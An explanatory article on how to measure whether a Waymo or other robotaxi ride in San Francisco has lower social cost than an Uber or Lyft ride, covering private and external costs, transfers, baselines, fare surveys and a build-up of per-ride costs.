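# Is a Self-Driving Taxi Cheaper Than a Human-Driven One Once Its Effects on Others Are Counted? How to Measure the Answer

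## What the question asks and why the fare does not answer it

A robotaxi is a car that carries paying passengers without a human driving it, either from inside or remotely. In San Francisco the best-known operator is Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet. Its cars compete with ride-hailing services, chiefly Uber and Lyft, through which people use an app to order rides from human drivers in their own cars. Whether the robotaxi is cheaper depends partly on what the companies spend and partly on how the rides affect everyone else on the street, because cars crash, hold up traffic, pollute and take up curb space. Economists combine the two by comparing social cost, which is roughly everything a ride uses up or damages, whoever bears the loss.

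Axios' *Tesla's robotaxis win on price, lose on wait times* reports average prices of $19.69 for Waymo and $17.47 for Uber, recorded by the fare-comparison app Obi between late November 2025 and January 1, 2026. At those prices, a rider crossing San Francisco who cares only about money takes the Uber and saves $2.22. But the Uber may cost more overall once both rides' effects on other people are counted.

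One reason is that a fare can be well above or below what the ride costs to provide. Waymo is part of Alphabet's Other Bets division, which took in $372 million and made an operating loss of $2.05 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Hong (2026), *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion*. Dividing that loss by the number of rides would not give a cost per ride, because the division includes other businesses and Waymo is also spending on places where it has no riders yet, such as Toronto, where it expects its first in 2028. But a loss that large is a good reason not to treat $19.69 as the cost of providing a ride.

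The other reason is that the fare does not show the effects on people outside the car. In *Regulating Robotaxis*, the law professors Smith and Wansley list pollution, congestion, road wear and loss of privacy among the harms that robotaxis could do, and they expect these to fall largely on people who neither run the service nor ride in it. Human-driven cars do most of the same harms, so the comparison should count only the differences, some of which favor robotaxis and some human drivers. According to Waymo's own analysis, its cars have 82 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers on comparable roads. But 47.9 percent of the miles its cars drove in California in the third quarter of 2026 were without a rider, according to Hubbard's *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (2026).

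### Private cost, external cost, transfers and social cost

The private cost of a ride is what its provider spends on it, including a normal return on capital, meaning what investors could have earned on the same money at similar risk. Suppose a robotaxi costs $320 a day to own, charge, clean, insure and supervise, and gives 20 rides. (The numbers in these examples are invented.) The private cost is $16 a ride, whether the company charges $19 and keeps the extra $3 or charges $12 to win customers and its shareholders cover the other $4. A ride with a human driver has two providers, the app company and the driver, so its private cost includes the driver's car, fuel and time as well as the company's software and support staff.

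An external cost is harm or expense that a ride imposes on people who are not party to it and are not compensated. Suppose a robotaxi stops in a traffic lane to let its passenger out, and ten drivers behind it wait 30 seconds each. Together they lose five minutes without compensation, which comes to $2 at $24 an hour.

The condition about compensation matters most for crashes. If a car knocks down a cyclist and does $1,000 of harm, the operator's insurer might pay $700. The operator bears that $700 through its premiums, so it is a private cost, and only the other $300 is external. An analyst who adds the full $1,000 to the premiums counts the $700 twice.

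A transfer is a payment that moves money from one party to another without using up resources. For example, a $1 city tax on the ride moves a dollar from the rider to the city, but the tax itself uses up no fuel, rubber or labor.

Drivers' pay is a harder case because part of it covers the use of a resource, the driver's time, and part is a transfer. Suppose a driver earns $12 for a ride, after car expenses, and could have earned $9 in the same time at the next best job. The $9 is the value of the driver's time, and the remaining $3 is a transfer. When a robotaxi takes the ride instead, $9 worth of time becomes free for other work, and the driver loses $3 that the rider or the company now keeps. A city may care a good deal about the driver's loss of that $3 and who gains it, but the transfer does not make the robotaxi ride more expensive in total. If the driver finds no other work, the time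 is worth less than $9, so doing without a driver saves less.

Social cost is private cost, minus taxes, plus external cost. The invented robotaxi ride costs its operator $16, including the $1 tax, and causes $2 of delay to others, so its social cost is $16 − $1 + $2 = $17. If the matching human-driven ride has a private cost of $15, also including $1 of tax, and does $3.50 of harm to others, its social cost is $15 − $1 + $3.50 = $17.50. The robotaxi ride then has the lower social cost, even though it costs its provider more. If the harm is $2.50 instead, the human-driven ride has the lower social cost by 50 cents.

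The rider's own time fits neither category, because the provider does not pay for it and the rider is a party to the ride. If riders wait longer for one service than for the other, the comparison needs a separate line for that difference.

A little algebra ties all this back to the fare. Write F for the fare, m for what the provider earns above private cost (negative if investors are subsidizing the ride), T for the taxes within private cost, and E for external cost. Private cost is then F − m, and

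social cost = F − m − T + E.

The difference in social cost between two rides is therefore the difference in F, minus the difference in m, minus the difference in T, plus the difference in E. The app shows only the difference in F, which is $2.22 for Waymo minus Uber. Suppose taxes are equal, Uber and its driver just break even, and Waymo loses $4 on the ride. Then the Waymo ride is $6.22 more expensive before counting external costs, and it would have to do $6.22 less harm to other people than the Uber ride to have the same social cost. If Waymo instead makes $3 on the ride at the same fares, its ride is 78 cents cheaper before counting external costs.

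### Charging for the harm

The classic remedy for external costs is to charge for them, as the British economist A. C. Pigou proposed in *The Economics of Welfare* (1920). In one of his examples, two roads join the same two towns, one wide but rough, the other smooth but narrow. Drivers crowd onto the narrow road until it is no better than the rough one. A toll that shifts some of them to the rough road leaves those drivers no worse off, because the two routes had become equally bad, and it speeds up everyone who stays on the narrow road.

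A charge equal to a taxi ride's external cost makes the rider face the full cost of the ride. For example, leaving taxes aside, a ride might cost $16 to provide, sell for $16 and do $2 of harm to others. Someone who values the ride at $17 will take it, gaining $1 while other people lose $2. A $2 charge raises the price to $18, so that person walks or takes the bus instead, and the $2 loss is avoided. Someone who values the ride at $25 still takes it, which is the right result because the ride is worth more than its full cost. Economists call this pricing in, or internalizing, an externality, because the price now includes a cost that was previously left out of the rider's decision.

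The charge has to match the harm each ride does. A car that blocks a downtown lane at 5:30 p.m. does far more harm than the same car at 3 a.m., so a flat fee will be too low for the first ride and too high for the second. The delay to drivers stuck behind the car still belongs in the social cost after the charge is paid, because the charge only transfers money to the city.

Charging only one of two competitors can also increase harm. If a robotaxi ride does $2 of harm and pays a $2 charge, while a human-driven ride does $3 of harm and pays nothing, the charge pushes riders toward the more harmful car. Smith and Wansley want regulation that minimally distorts how people choose to travel. They also note that rules of this kind are politically easier to impose on a few fleet owners than on tens of millions of motorists. That is probably true, and it could lead a city to charge only robotaxis.

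If every ride, self-driving or human-driven, carried the right charge for its effects on others, and competition held fares down to cost, we could answer the question by comparing the two fares.

### The services at the end of 2026

Most of the American evidence on driverless rides comes from Waymo. The company operates in 15 metropolitan areas (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*), and its recall filings in November 2026 covered 4,488 vehicles, according to the forecasting site FutureSearch. Waymo's public ridership figure has hardly changed since March, when it announced 500,000 paid rides a week (Oh, *Waymo’s now serving more than 500,000 paid robotaxi rides every week*). On November 17 a spokesperson still put it at "over half a million." FutureSearch infers from the growth in fleet and mileage that the true number is between 550,000 and 700,000.

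California has the largest share of this. Hubbard counted 1,528,823 Waymo rides there in September, or about 357,000 a week, using data from the state's Public Utilities Commission. San Francisco has the biggest single fleet, which *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) puts at more than 1,200 cars, citing a Bloomberg estimate. These numbers will date quickly because Waymo wants about 20,000 vehicles worldwide by the end of 2027, according to *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold* (Herger, 2026).

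The service also changed on November 11, when the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after they repeatedly entered construction zones. Waymo then stopped freeway rides everywhere it had offered them: the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Rides on ordinary streets continue, and the department has set no timetable for lifting the restriction. This makes little difference to a short trip inside San Francisco, but a trip down the Peninsula now takes a slower road. Averages from earlier in the year therefore describe a somewhat different service. An earlier freeway pause lasted from May to late July, and the average Waymo ride in California rose from 3.93 miles in the second quarter to 4.25 in the third, though Hubbard doubts that freeways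 account for all of the increase.

Removing the driver does not by itself lower the fare. Zoox, which Amazon owns, builds a pod with no steering wheel or pedals. A federal exemption allows up to 2,500 of these vehicles a year in commercial service, and Zoox was due to start charging riders in Las Vegas on August 10, 2026. Carscoops' *Zoox Robotaxi Skips The Human Driver* relays a Reuters report that prices would be close to the "comfort" tier at other ride-hailing companies, which typically costs 20 to 40 percent more than a standard ride.

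Tesla's San Francisco fares do not show what a driverless ride costs. Obi found that they averaged $8.17, less than half of Waymo's. But the cars carried a paid safety monitor, Tesla could not legally run a fully driverless service in California, and Axios thought it likely that the company was subsidizing the rides. Tesla does run cars with no monitor elsewhere, mostly in Austin, where they covered 438,000 miles in one October week. *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Tesla's best week across all markets came to 558,000 miles, while Waymo averaged 3.90 million a week in the second quarter.

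### The steps of the calculation

The comparison takes seven steps, and the order matters because some of the later ones need numbers from the earlier ones.

1. Specify the comparison. Fix the trip, the hour and the baseline, which is the trip that the rider would have made, or not made, if the robotaxi had not been available. A robotaxi that replaces an Uber and one that replaces a bus ride can get opposite verdicts from the same cost figures.

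2. Measure the private cost of each ride, from what the providers spend and not from what they charge.

3. Measure and value crashes. Estimate how often each kind of car crashes per mile and how badly, put a money value on the harm, and leave out whatever the insurance premiums in step 2 already cover.

4. Count miles. Harm mostly comes per mile driven, while the comparison is per ride. Hubbard's third-quarter figures for California (33.3 million miles, 4.08 million rides) work out at about 8.2 miles of driving for each ride, of which the passenger was aboard for 4.25. A harm of 10 cents a mile is 43 cents a ride on the shorter distance and 82 cents on the longer one. The human driver's empty miles need the same treatment.

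5. Value delay and the other effects: the time that other people lose behind moving and stopped cars, then pollution, road wear and parking. Some effects, surveillance by the cars' cameras among them, have no agreed price. List those beside the total, since leaving them out amounts to pricing them at zero.

6. Net out taxes. Subtract the taxes and fees that sit inside private cost, and check that no charge appears as a cost alongside the harm it was meant to cover.

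7. Add up each ride, take the difference, and then repeat the sum with the low and high values of every uncertain number to see which of them can change the sign.

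## Choosing what to compare

Before collecting data, an analyst has to decide what counts as one unit of travel, what the rider would have done without the robotaxi, and whether to measure the cost of one more ride or of all the rides in a city. Each decision can change which car comes out cheaper, even when analysts agree on every fact.

### The unit

An analyst can state costs per vehicle mile, per passenger-carrying mile, per passenger mile (two people riding three miles together make six passenger miles) or per trip. *Millions of Trips, “Waymo” Empty Miles* (Abdelhalim, 2026) totals Waymo's reports to California's regulator from August 2023 through December 2025: 86.3 million vehicle miles, 13.8 million trips and 19.3 million passengers. The average trip took 6.3 vehicle miles, about 3.4 of them with someone aboard, and carried 1.4 passengers. If the social cost of such a trip is $17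 (an invented figure), that is $2.72 per vehicle mile, $5.07 per passenger-carrying mile and roughly $3.62 per passenger mile.

Changing the unit can also change which car looks cleaner. *The Energy and Environmental Effects of New and Future Mobility* (Ward, 2020) cites a finding that ride-hailing cars get 25.5 miles per gallon and private cars 22.3, so the ride-hailing car looks cleaner per vehicle mile. But *Barriers to Reducing the Carbon Footprint of Transportation Part 1* (Giller, Compostella and colleagues, 2024) reports that California's ride-hailing fleet emitted about 50 percent more greenhouse gas per passenger mile in 2018 than the state's average car. Ride-hailing drivers cover many miles without passengers, which raises emissions per passenger mile.

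Empty miles also reduce the safety advantage of robotaxis, but they do not reverse it. The transportation writer David Zipper disagrees with the companies on this point, telling Streetsblog San Francisco (2026) that the empty miles "seem to counteract the safety claims" they make. By Waymo's own analysis, its cars have 82 percent fewer injury crashes per mile, and Abdelhalim's totals imply about 1.9 miles of driving for every mile with a rider. Multiplying 0.18 by 1.9 gives 0.34, so a Waymo trip would still have about 66 percent fewer injury crashes than the same trip in a private car that drove no empty miles. However, a robotaxi holds up traffic about as much per mile as any other car, so nearly doubling the miles nearly doubles the delay it causes.

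The trip is usually the right unit because it is what the rider wants. If a robotaxi circles the block for two more miles, its total cost rises but its cost per vehicle mile falls. Counting only the miles driven with passengers removes that distortion but leaves a smaller one. A $16 ride over four miles costs $4 per mile, while a roundabout $17 ride over five miles between the same two corners costs only $3.40 per mile. Cost per passenger mile also falls when more people share a ride, so a service can look cheap because families happen to use it.

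A comparison of cost per trip should hold the starting point, destination, hour and number of passengers fixed. The average Waymo trip and the average Uber trip may differ in length, hour and neighborhood, so dividing each company's total cost by its number of trips compares different journeys.

### The baseline

Suppose again that a robotaxi ride has a social cost of $17 and the matching Uber ride $17.50. The robotaxi ride lowers social cost by 50 cents if the rider would otherwise have taken the Uber, but raises it by nearly $17 if the rider would have walked.

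Research on human-driven ride-hailing shows that the external cost a ride adds depends heavily on what it replaces. *Air Pollution, Greenhouse Gas, and Traffic Externality Benefits and Costs* (Ward, Michalek and Samaras, 2021) estimates that moving a trip from the traveler's own car to an Uber or Lyft adds 32 to 37 cents of external cost. A ride-hailing car usually arrives with its engine warm, which avoids the burst of pollution from a cold start. *Who's Paying For Your Uber?* (Carroll, 2021) puts the saving in health costs at about 11 cents, but extra driving between riders more than cancels it. When the ride replaces transit, walking or cycling, the added external cost is about three times as large, or $1.20 a trip according to Canary Media. Electric cars reduce the increase by only 16 to 17 percent, so Waymo's electric fleet would still add external costs, although a large enough cut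 in crashes might offset them.

The cost of using a private car as the baseline depends on whether the owner keeps it. An owner who leaves the car at home for an evening saves fuel, wear and perhaps parking, while one who sells it also saves the loan payments and insurance.

The bus is also an awkward comparison because it would have run anyway. One passenger's absence saves almost nothing, so nearly the whole cost of the robotaxi ride is extra. When many passengers leave, there are other effects. Grant and Sturgeon (2024) studied a decade of hourly ridership on Bay Area transit routes and found long-term losses of more than 10 percent after ride-hailing arrived. They estimated lost fares and social costs at $100 million each in 2013, rising to $200 million each by 2018. The lost fares are a transfer as long as service stays the same, but if the agency cuts a route to save money, the remaining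 passengers' longer waits are a real cost.

Robotaxis look best when compared with a drunk driver's car, because the ride then prevents unusually dangerous driving. This comparison applies only if the rider would otherwise have driven rather than, say, called an Uber. It is unclear how often ride-hailing prevents drunk driving. *Ride-hailing and Urban Transportation* (Hall, 2026) cites one careful estimate that ride-hailing cut traffic deaths by 5.2 percent where it operates in the United States, but also a review of many studies in which the average effect on deaths was close to zero.

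The baseline for an induced trip costs nothing, so the robotaxi always costs more. But the trip may well be worth its full cost, because the rider gains from it too. Hall cites an estimate that riders on UberX, Uber's standard service, gained $1.60 in value beyond the fare for every dollar they spent. The same reasoning applies to someone who pays for a car instead of taking the bus because the car is faster. Whenever the baseline is a different kind of travel, the analyst should compare the extra cost with the rider's gain.

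### What riders would otherwise have done

Uber and Waymo suggest different baselines. According to Streetsblog NYC's *Waymo Means Way Mo’ Cars, According To Uber Docs* (2026), Uber told investors that robotaxis had enlarged San Francisco's whole ride-hailing market, while a Waymo policy manager told a New York audience that the company wants to be an alternative to the private car. Both companies have reason to offer reassurance, Uber to its shareholders and Waymo to cities. Uber and Lyft also promised to reduce car ownership, but Ward found that their arrival raised vehicle registrations in American urban areas by 0.7 percent on average, though his state-level estimate showed a fall.

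Customers' receipts are better evidence than what either company says. YipitData's *Uber Riders Who Adopted Waymo Grew Total Rideshare Trips 11.0%* (2026) compares 268 Uber customers who started using Waymo in late 2025 with 9,493 in the same markets who never did. Between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, Uber trips fell 13.8 percent among the Waymo adopters and 13.2 percent among the others. The adopters' total rides across Uber, Lyft and Waymo rose from 22.8 to 25.3 per person, while the other group's fell from 12.9 to 11.4. Taken at face value, these figures suggest that Waymo replaced hardly any Uber rides. If so, the usual comparison between Waymo and Uber is the wrong one for most of these customers' Waymo trips.

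This evidence is limited. The adopters were few and rode unusually often, and they may have tried Waymo because they were already starting to travel more. Receipts also don't show the bus rides, walks and drives that a new ride replaced, so an additional ride-hailing trip may not be an induced trip.

Researchers try to fill that gap with surveys. Clewlow and Mishra's random survey of 4,094 adults found that without ride-hailing, people would have walked, cycled, taken transit or stayed home for 49 to 61 percent of their ride-hailing trips, according to Streetsblog California's *Uber and Lyft Are Cannibalizing Transit in Major American Cities* (2017). Giller and colleagues had more detailed data from 2018 and 2019, collected through a phone app that tracked Californians for a week and asked how they would have made each trip if "Uber, Lyft, or similar services did not exist at all." Of the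 7,333 rides in the Bay Area, San Diego and greater Los Angeles, 30 percent replaced transit and 5.8 percent were induced, meaning that people would not otherwise have made the trip. Bay Area residents were the most likely to say they would have taken transit. Induced trips were most common at night and for leisure, and few people would have walked or cycled more than a mile.

Even within one project, the shares depend on how the analyst handles the sample. The surveys deliberately collected extra ride-hailing trips. To correct for this, the researchers reweighted part of the data, which also included Sacramento. In that part, transit's share was 21 percent, and 8 percent of trips would not have happened otherwise.

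More fundamentally, people asked about a single trip take their current circumstances as given, including whether they own a car. Hall imagines a traveler who sold her car because ride-hailing covers her urgent trips. Asked how she would have made today's trip without Uber, she truthfully answers that she would have taken the bus. But if ride-hailing had never existed, she would have kept the car and driven most days. The survey therefore records a lost bus fare and misses all the driving she gave up.

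For robotaxis, the California question also removes too many alternatives, because people must imagine a city without Uber, which many robotaxi riders would otherwise have used. A better question would be: "If robotaxis had not been available, but Uber, Lyft and everything else had been, how would you have made this trip, if at all?" Recent studies of Bay Area robotaxi riders have focused on other questions. In *Trust in the wild*, Guirado, Oum and colleagues (2026) surveyed 811 residents, including 376 passengers, and found that 82 percent of passengers trusted the cars to be safe, compared with 43 to 45 percent of other people. Greifenstein and colleagues (2026) studied what drives the use of robotaxis in San Francisco, and Abdelhalim cites their work as evidence that broad social acceptance lags behind individual interest. These findings help predict who will ride, but calculating a weighted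 baseline requires data on what each trip replaced.

Until someone surveys robotaxi riders, an analyst can estimate the mix by assuming what share of robotaxi rides replaced ride-hailing and dividing the rest according to the older survey. The table assumes that half replaced ride-hailing, uses the reweighted California shares for the rest, and treats a taxi as costing the same as an Uber. The dollar figures are invented.

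| What the rider would have done | Share in the California survey | Weight in the mix | Social cost | Weight × cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber or Lyft | not an option | 50% | $17.50 | $8.75 |
| Taxi | 28% | 14% | $17.50 | $2.45 |
| Own car | 19% | 9.5% | $8.00 | $0.76 |
| Ride with someone else | 12% | 6% | $4.00 | $0.24 |
| Transit | 21% | 10.5% | $1.00 | $0.11 |
| Walk or cycle | 9% | 4.5% | $0 | $0 |
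| No trip | 8% | 4% | $0 | $0 |
| Another destination or other | 3% | 1.5% | $8.00 | $0.12 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | | $12.43 |

The $17 robotaxi ride is 50 cents cheaper than an Uber and $4.57 more expensive than the mix. At these costs, it would have to replace Uber or Lyft about 95 percent of the time to break even. The weights should also match the type of trip being studied, since a mix drawn from weekday commutes doesn't represent rides home from a bar well.

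### One more ride or a whole city

The average cost of a ride is the total cost divided by the number of rides, and the marginal cost is what one more ride adds. The invented robotaxi that costs $320 a day averages $16 over its 20 rides, but a twenty-first ride at a quiet hour might add only $3 for electricity, cleaning and wear. An extra Uber ride always takes the driver's time, so its marginal cost may stay near the average. If both are $14, the Uber is $2 cheaper on average, but the robotaxi is $11 cheaper for one more ride.

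Truslow and Higgins, in a paper for the Eno Center for Transportation, explain that the two measures differ so much because robotaxi companies pay heavily up front for cars and mapping, and then relatively little per trip. They also explain why the $3 ride isn't available at busy times. Demand jumps at commuting hours, on weekend nights and in bad weather, and a company that wants its expensive cars busy all day won't buy enough of them for the peak. More human drivers work when pay rises, but one more robotaxi ride at 6 p.m. on a wet Friday means buying another car or making another customer wait. Lyft, which stands to gain if human drivers keep a place in the market, helped pay for the paper, but the reasoning about fixed costs doesn't depend on that.

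The external cost of an added mile can also differ from that of an average mile. For example, an extra car on a crowded street can cause more delay than the average car there. Ward found published estimates in which an added mile costs others 0 to 60 percent more than an average mile. Allowing for that range raised his estimate of ride-hailing's net external cost by 27 percent.

Whether to compare marginal or average costs depends on who is deciding. Someone choosing a ride tonight needs the marginal cost of both cars. A city deciding whether to admit a fleet for ten years needs average costs, because in that time the company must replace the cars and pay for the depots. Comparing a robotaxi's marginal cost with an Uber's average cost is wrong for both decisions and biased in the robotaxi's favor.

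The date of the comparison also matters. Robotaxi services are still young, and a mature fleet would probably spread the cost of its staff and equipment over more rides. A study that uses a forecast for the 2032 robotaxi should compare it with a forecast for the 2032 Uber, which is more likely than today's to be electric and to have good automatic braking.

Multiplying the result for one ride by the number of rides will not give the effect of replacing every human driver in San Francisco. On a crowded street, delay rises faster than traffic, and thousands of drivers looking for work at once would find worse jobs than one driver would. Travelers also adjust, and Hall suggests that they change how they travel almost immediately, which cars they own over perhaps three to five years, and where they live over decades. Experience with ride-hailing gives little reason for confidence about the outcome,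 since estimates of its effect on travel times in the research Hall reviews range from 4.5 percent shorter to 29 percent longer.

### The difference as a formula

Once these choices are fixed, the difference in social cost for a trip is

D = (K₁ − K₀) + Σᵢ (hᵢ₁ d₁ − hᵢ₀ d₀).

The subscript 1 stands for the robotaxi and 0 for the baseline. D is the difference in dollars per trip, and a negative D means the robotaxi is cheaper. K is private cost minus taxes. The letter i indexes the effects on other people, such as crashes, delay and pollution, and Σᵢ means the sum over those effects. For each effect, h is the uncompensated harm to others in dollars per vehicle mile. The number of vehicle miles the trip causes, including empty ones, is d.

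Take a daytime trip with invented numbers. The robotaxi costs $15 to provide and drives 8 miles in all, and the Uber costs $14 and drives 7. Crashes cost other people 5 cents a mile for the robotaxi and 25 cents for the Uber, and delay costs 30 cents a mile for both. Then

D = (15 − 14) + (0.05 × 8 − 0.25 × 7) + (0.30 × 8 − 0.30 × 7) = 1.00 − 1.35 + 0.30 = −0.05.

The robotaxi is cheaper by 5 cents. If the same trip is at 2 a.m., delay is close to zero. When the baseline is the rider's own car, which costs $5 to use and drives 4 miles, D is 10 + 0.40 − 1.00 = $9.40 with a sober driver. If the driver is drunk and causes 15 times as much crash harm per mile, D is 10 + 0.40 − 15.00 = −$4.60, which makes the robotaxi clearly cheaper.

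The other baselines fit the same formula. K₀ and d₀ are both zero for an induced trip and nearly zero for a bus that would have run anyway. For a mix of alternatives, the analyst should calculate D against each one and take the weighted average. Averaging harm per mile and miles per trip separately, then multiplying them, gives the wrong answer whenever trips with more harm per mile are also longer. A few harms, such as blocking a lane at the drop-off or starting a cold engine, occur per trip rather than per mile, so they enter the formula as separate dollar amounts.

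### Wording that could settle a bet

Two people could bet on the question "For paid trips of two to five miles within San Francisco between July 1 and September 30, 2027, was the average social cost of a Waymo ride lower than that of a standard, unshared Uber or Lyft ride between the same points at the same hour?" A bet on whether robotaxis are "cheaper for society" couldn't be settled, because the loser could always choose another unit or baseline afterwards. Even for the more specific bet, they would have to agree on the following terms in advance.

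- Costs are those of the fleets as they stood that quarter, including cars, depots and support staff but leaving out research and expansion into other cities.
- Robotaxi miles and trips come from the companies' quarterly reports to the California Public Utilities Commission. Abdelhalim notes that operators' confidentiality claims keep much of these reports secret, and the monthly totals he could use cover all of California. The bet therefore applies the statewide ratio of empty to passenger-carrying miles to San Francisco.
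- Crash rates come from Waymo's latest published comparison with its benchmark crash rate, or from a named independent analysis if the parties don't trust the company's.
- The value of a statistical life and the value of an hour's delay come from the US Department of Transportation guidance in force on September 30, 2027.
- If Waymo has not published its cost per ride by June 30, 2028, three referees named at the start each estimate it, and the median counts. Every other number has a written default, such as a figure from a named study for Uber's empty miles.
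- A difference of less than 25 cents is a tie.

The rule for missing data deserves the most thought. Cancelling the bet if Waymo does not publish its costs would bias the forecast, because a company is more likely to publish costs that look good. The forecast would apply only if Waymo chose to disclose, so it would make robotaxis look cheaper than they are. Referees' estimates are less exact, but they avoid that bias.

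Parties who can't agree on referees can bet on a single term of the formula. For example, they could bet on whether passengers will be aboard for at least 60 percent of Waymo's California miles in the third quarter of 2027, because settling that bet requires no estimate of cost.

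## Measuring what each ride costs to provide

Waymo does not publish what it spends on a ride, so most comparisons begin with fares, which anyone can look up.

### What the fares are

The company behind the Obi app has surveyed San Francisco fares at least three times. The first survey gathered hour-by-hour prices on nearly 90,000 rides, according to the company's announcement, *First In-Depth Analysis of Waymo’s Entry into the Rideshare Market Released*. Its averages below come from Futurism's *Waymo Money*. The second survey used 94,348 simulated requests, according to Particle News' *Tesla undercuts on robotaxi price as Waymo closes gap*. The third used customers' searches in the app, and Obi (2026) reported that average fares had risen since December by 18 percent at Waymo, 5 percent at Uber and 12 percent at Lyft. The last row applies those increases to the row above it.

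| Survey dates | Waymo | Uber | Lyft | Waymo above Uber |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 25 to April 25, 2025 | $20.43 | $15.58 | $14.44 | 31% |
| November 27, 2025 to January 1, 2026 | $19.69 | $17.47 | $15.47 | 13% |
| March 1 to April 14, 2026 | about $23.20 | about $18.30 | about $17.30 | 27% |

The change from the second survey to the third is hard to interpret. Simulated requests and real searches probably cover different trips. Obi also says that Uber's and Lyft's average fares rose while their prices per mile fell slightly, because those two companies have more of the long rides. So at least part of the increase in their average fares came from longer trips. The four services' averages therefore do not cover quite the same trips, although Obi describes the routes as identical.

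Medians are less sensitive than means to a few long, expensive rides. In its winter survey, Obi (2026) found median prices of $17.25 for Waymo, $14.94 for Uber and $12.99 for Lyft. The gap between the Waymo and Uber medians is $2.31, almost the same as the gap between their means.

Average prices per mile are more misleading. Social Capital's *Autonomous Driving*, a briefing from a venture capital firm, gives Waymo's San Francisco price as $9.58 a mile. At that price, an average California ride of 4.25 miles would cost about $41, roughly twice the average fare in any of the surveys. This is probably because Waymo's minimum charge makes short rides very expensive per mile, and a simple average gives a half-mile ride as much weight as a ten-mile one.

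### Adjusting the fares

The price quoted in an app excludes the tip. In the winter survey, a rider who tipped the Uber driver 13 percent paid as much as a Waymo rider. By spring, the tip had to be about 27 percent for the two to pay the same. Many riders tip nothing, so the right adjustment is to add the average tip over all Uber rides, including those without a tip.

Uber has the shortest average wait at 3.15 minutes, compared with 5.14 for Lyft and 5.74 for Waymo, according to Particle News. If a rider's time is worth $24 an hour, the extra 2.59 minutes of waiting for a Waymo instead of an Uber cost $1.04. This cost is in addition to the $2.22 fare gap and equals nearly half of it. It belongs on the separate line for the rider's own time.

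Surge pricing, which raises fares when demand is high, can outweigh both adjustments. Futurism reports that at peak hours in spring 2025 a Waymo cost almost $9.50 more than an Uber and $11 more than a Lyft. Waymo's help page, *Trip pricing*, lists demand at the time of the request and around the pickup and dropoff points among the factors that can change a fare. An analyst should therefore compare quotes for the same route at the same minute. Many such quotes are needed, because Consumer Reports found that Uber and Lyft sold nearly identical rides at widely differing prices, according to CBS News' *Traffic, distance and algorithms*.

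Some regular customers also pay less than the listed fare. In June 2026 Waymo introduced an invitation-only subscription in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix that includes 10 percent credits, priority matching and free cancellations (Popa, 2026, *Waymo launches a $29.99/month subscription for its most frequent robotaxi riders*). Someone who takes 30 rides a month at $19.69 would earn about $59 in credits and pay $30 for the subscription, saving roughly 97 cents a ride.

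### Why a fare can differ from the cost

Even a perfectly adjusted fare is still a price, and companies can change their prices in an afternoon. Waymo's premium over Uber fell from 31 percent to 13 percent and then rose to 27 percent within about a year. The cost of cars and depots could hardly have fallen and risen again that fast.

A company with more customers than cars can charge above cost, because a lower price would mostly lengthen the wait. Consumers will also pay extra for the experience of riding in a robotaxi, according to an Obi finding reported by Axios. But a company may also charge less than cost to win customers. Zoox has given free rides in San Francisco, according to TechSpot's *Zoox is taking on Waymo in San Francisco with free rides*, even though its pods cost money to run. Waymo could be charging more than Uber and still less than it spends.

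Fares for human-driven rides have the same problem. Uber did not report an operating profit for a full year until 2023, so for most of its history investors were paying for part of the service. Now that it is profitable, some of its fares must exceed cost.

Revenue per ride is a useful check on listed fares. Asplund's *Waymo vs. Tesla vs. Baidu* cites an estimate by the research firm Sacra that Waymo was taking in $355 million a year as of February 2026. Waymo was then giving more than 400,000 rides a week, or about 21 million a year, so it received roughly $17 a ride. This is somewhat below the San Francisco average, as one would expect if other cities are cheaper or promotions are common. But like fares, revenue per ride measures what Waymo receives, not what it costs Waymo to provide the ride.

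### Building up the cost of a robotaxi ride

The alternative is to list everything a ride uses and put a price on each item. Platform Aeronaut's *Autonomous Rideshare Economics*, a framework for testing such estimates, starts with the car's purchase price and useful life, its annual miles, its average speed and trip length, and the hours it loses each day to charging, cleaning and maintenance. For a first estimate it is enough to separate what a company pays to keep a car in service for a day from what each trip adds. If A is the daily cost, n the number of paid trips a day and v the extra cost of one trip, then

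cost per trip = A/n + v.

**The car.** Social Capital puts the price of a Waymo vehicle, which has 40 sensors, at $75,000 to $120,000. To turn a price P into a yearly cost, an analyst can use the payment on a loan that the car exactly pays off over its life:

yearly cost = P × r / (1 − (1 + r)^−L),

where r is the return that investors require and L is the life in years. A $100,000 car that lasts five years, has no resale value and must earn 10 percent costs $26,380 a year, or $72 a day. Depreciation, the loss in the car's value, accounts for $20,000 of that. The other $6,380 is the return on capital, and leaving it out is an easy mistake because it does not appear on any repair bill or invoice. Waymo raised $16 billion from investors in February 2026 and borrowed another $5 billion in October, as Hong reports, and none of those people provided the money for free.

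Assuming that each car lasts five years may be generous. *Tesla Robotaxi vs Waymo* (Hale, 2026) put Waymo's fleet at about 3,000 cars in June. The fleet drove 3.90 million miles a week in the second quarter, which would be about 68,000 miles a year for each car, or 340,000 over five years. Few cars last that long, though electric cars that a company services every day might. The sensors and computers may also become obsolete before the motor wears out.

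**Electricity and wear.** California's third-quarter figures work out to 8.2 miles of driving for each ride. If a car uses 0.4 kilowatt-hours a mile and electricity costs 25 cents a kilowatt-hour, the electricity for each ride costs 82 cents. Tires and repairs at 12 cents a mile add 98 cents. Cleaning supplies and card fees add another $1.20, so v is $3.

**Remote staff.** Waymo's remote team helped its cars in California 161,824 times in the third quarter, or about four times per 100 rides, according to Hubbard. That is far less work than having a remote worker watch every car, which would save nothing over having a driver. If each case takes five minutes and a worker costs $40 an hour, help costs $3.33 per case, or 13 cents per ride. Workers also have to wait between cases, but if they were busy only a third of the time, the cost would still be only about 40 cents per ride. Hubbard notes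 that the rate per mile did not change when empty driving increased, so the need for help grows with miles rather than with rides.

Leah Kaplan of George Washington University explains in GW Engineering's *How Waymo's Autonomous Taxis May Reshape Rideshare Employment* (2025) that removing the driver splits the job into remote operations, customer support, fleet maintenance and incident coordination. A robotaxi company also has to pay someone to vacuum the back seat, find lost phones and notice flat tires, which a human driver would otherwise do.

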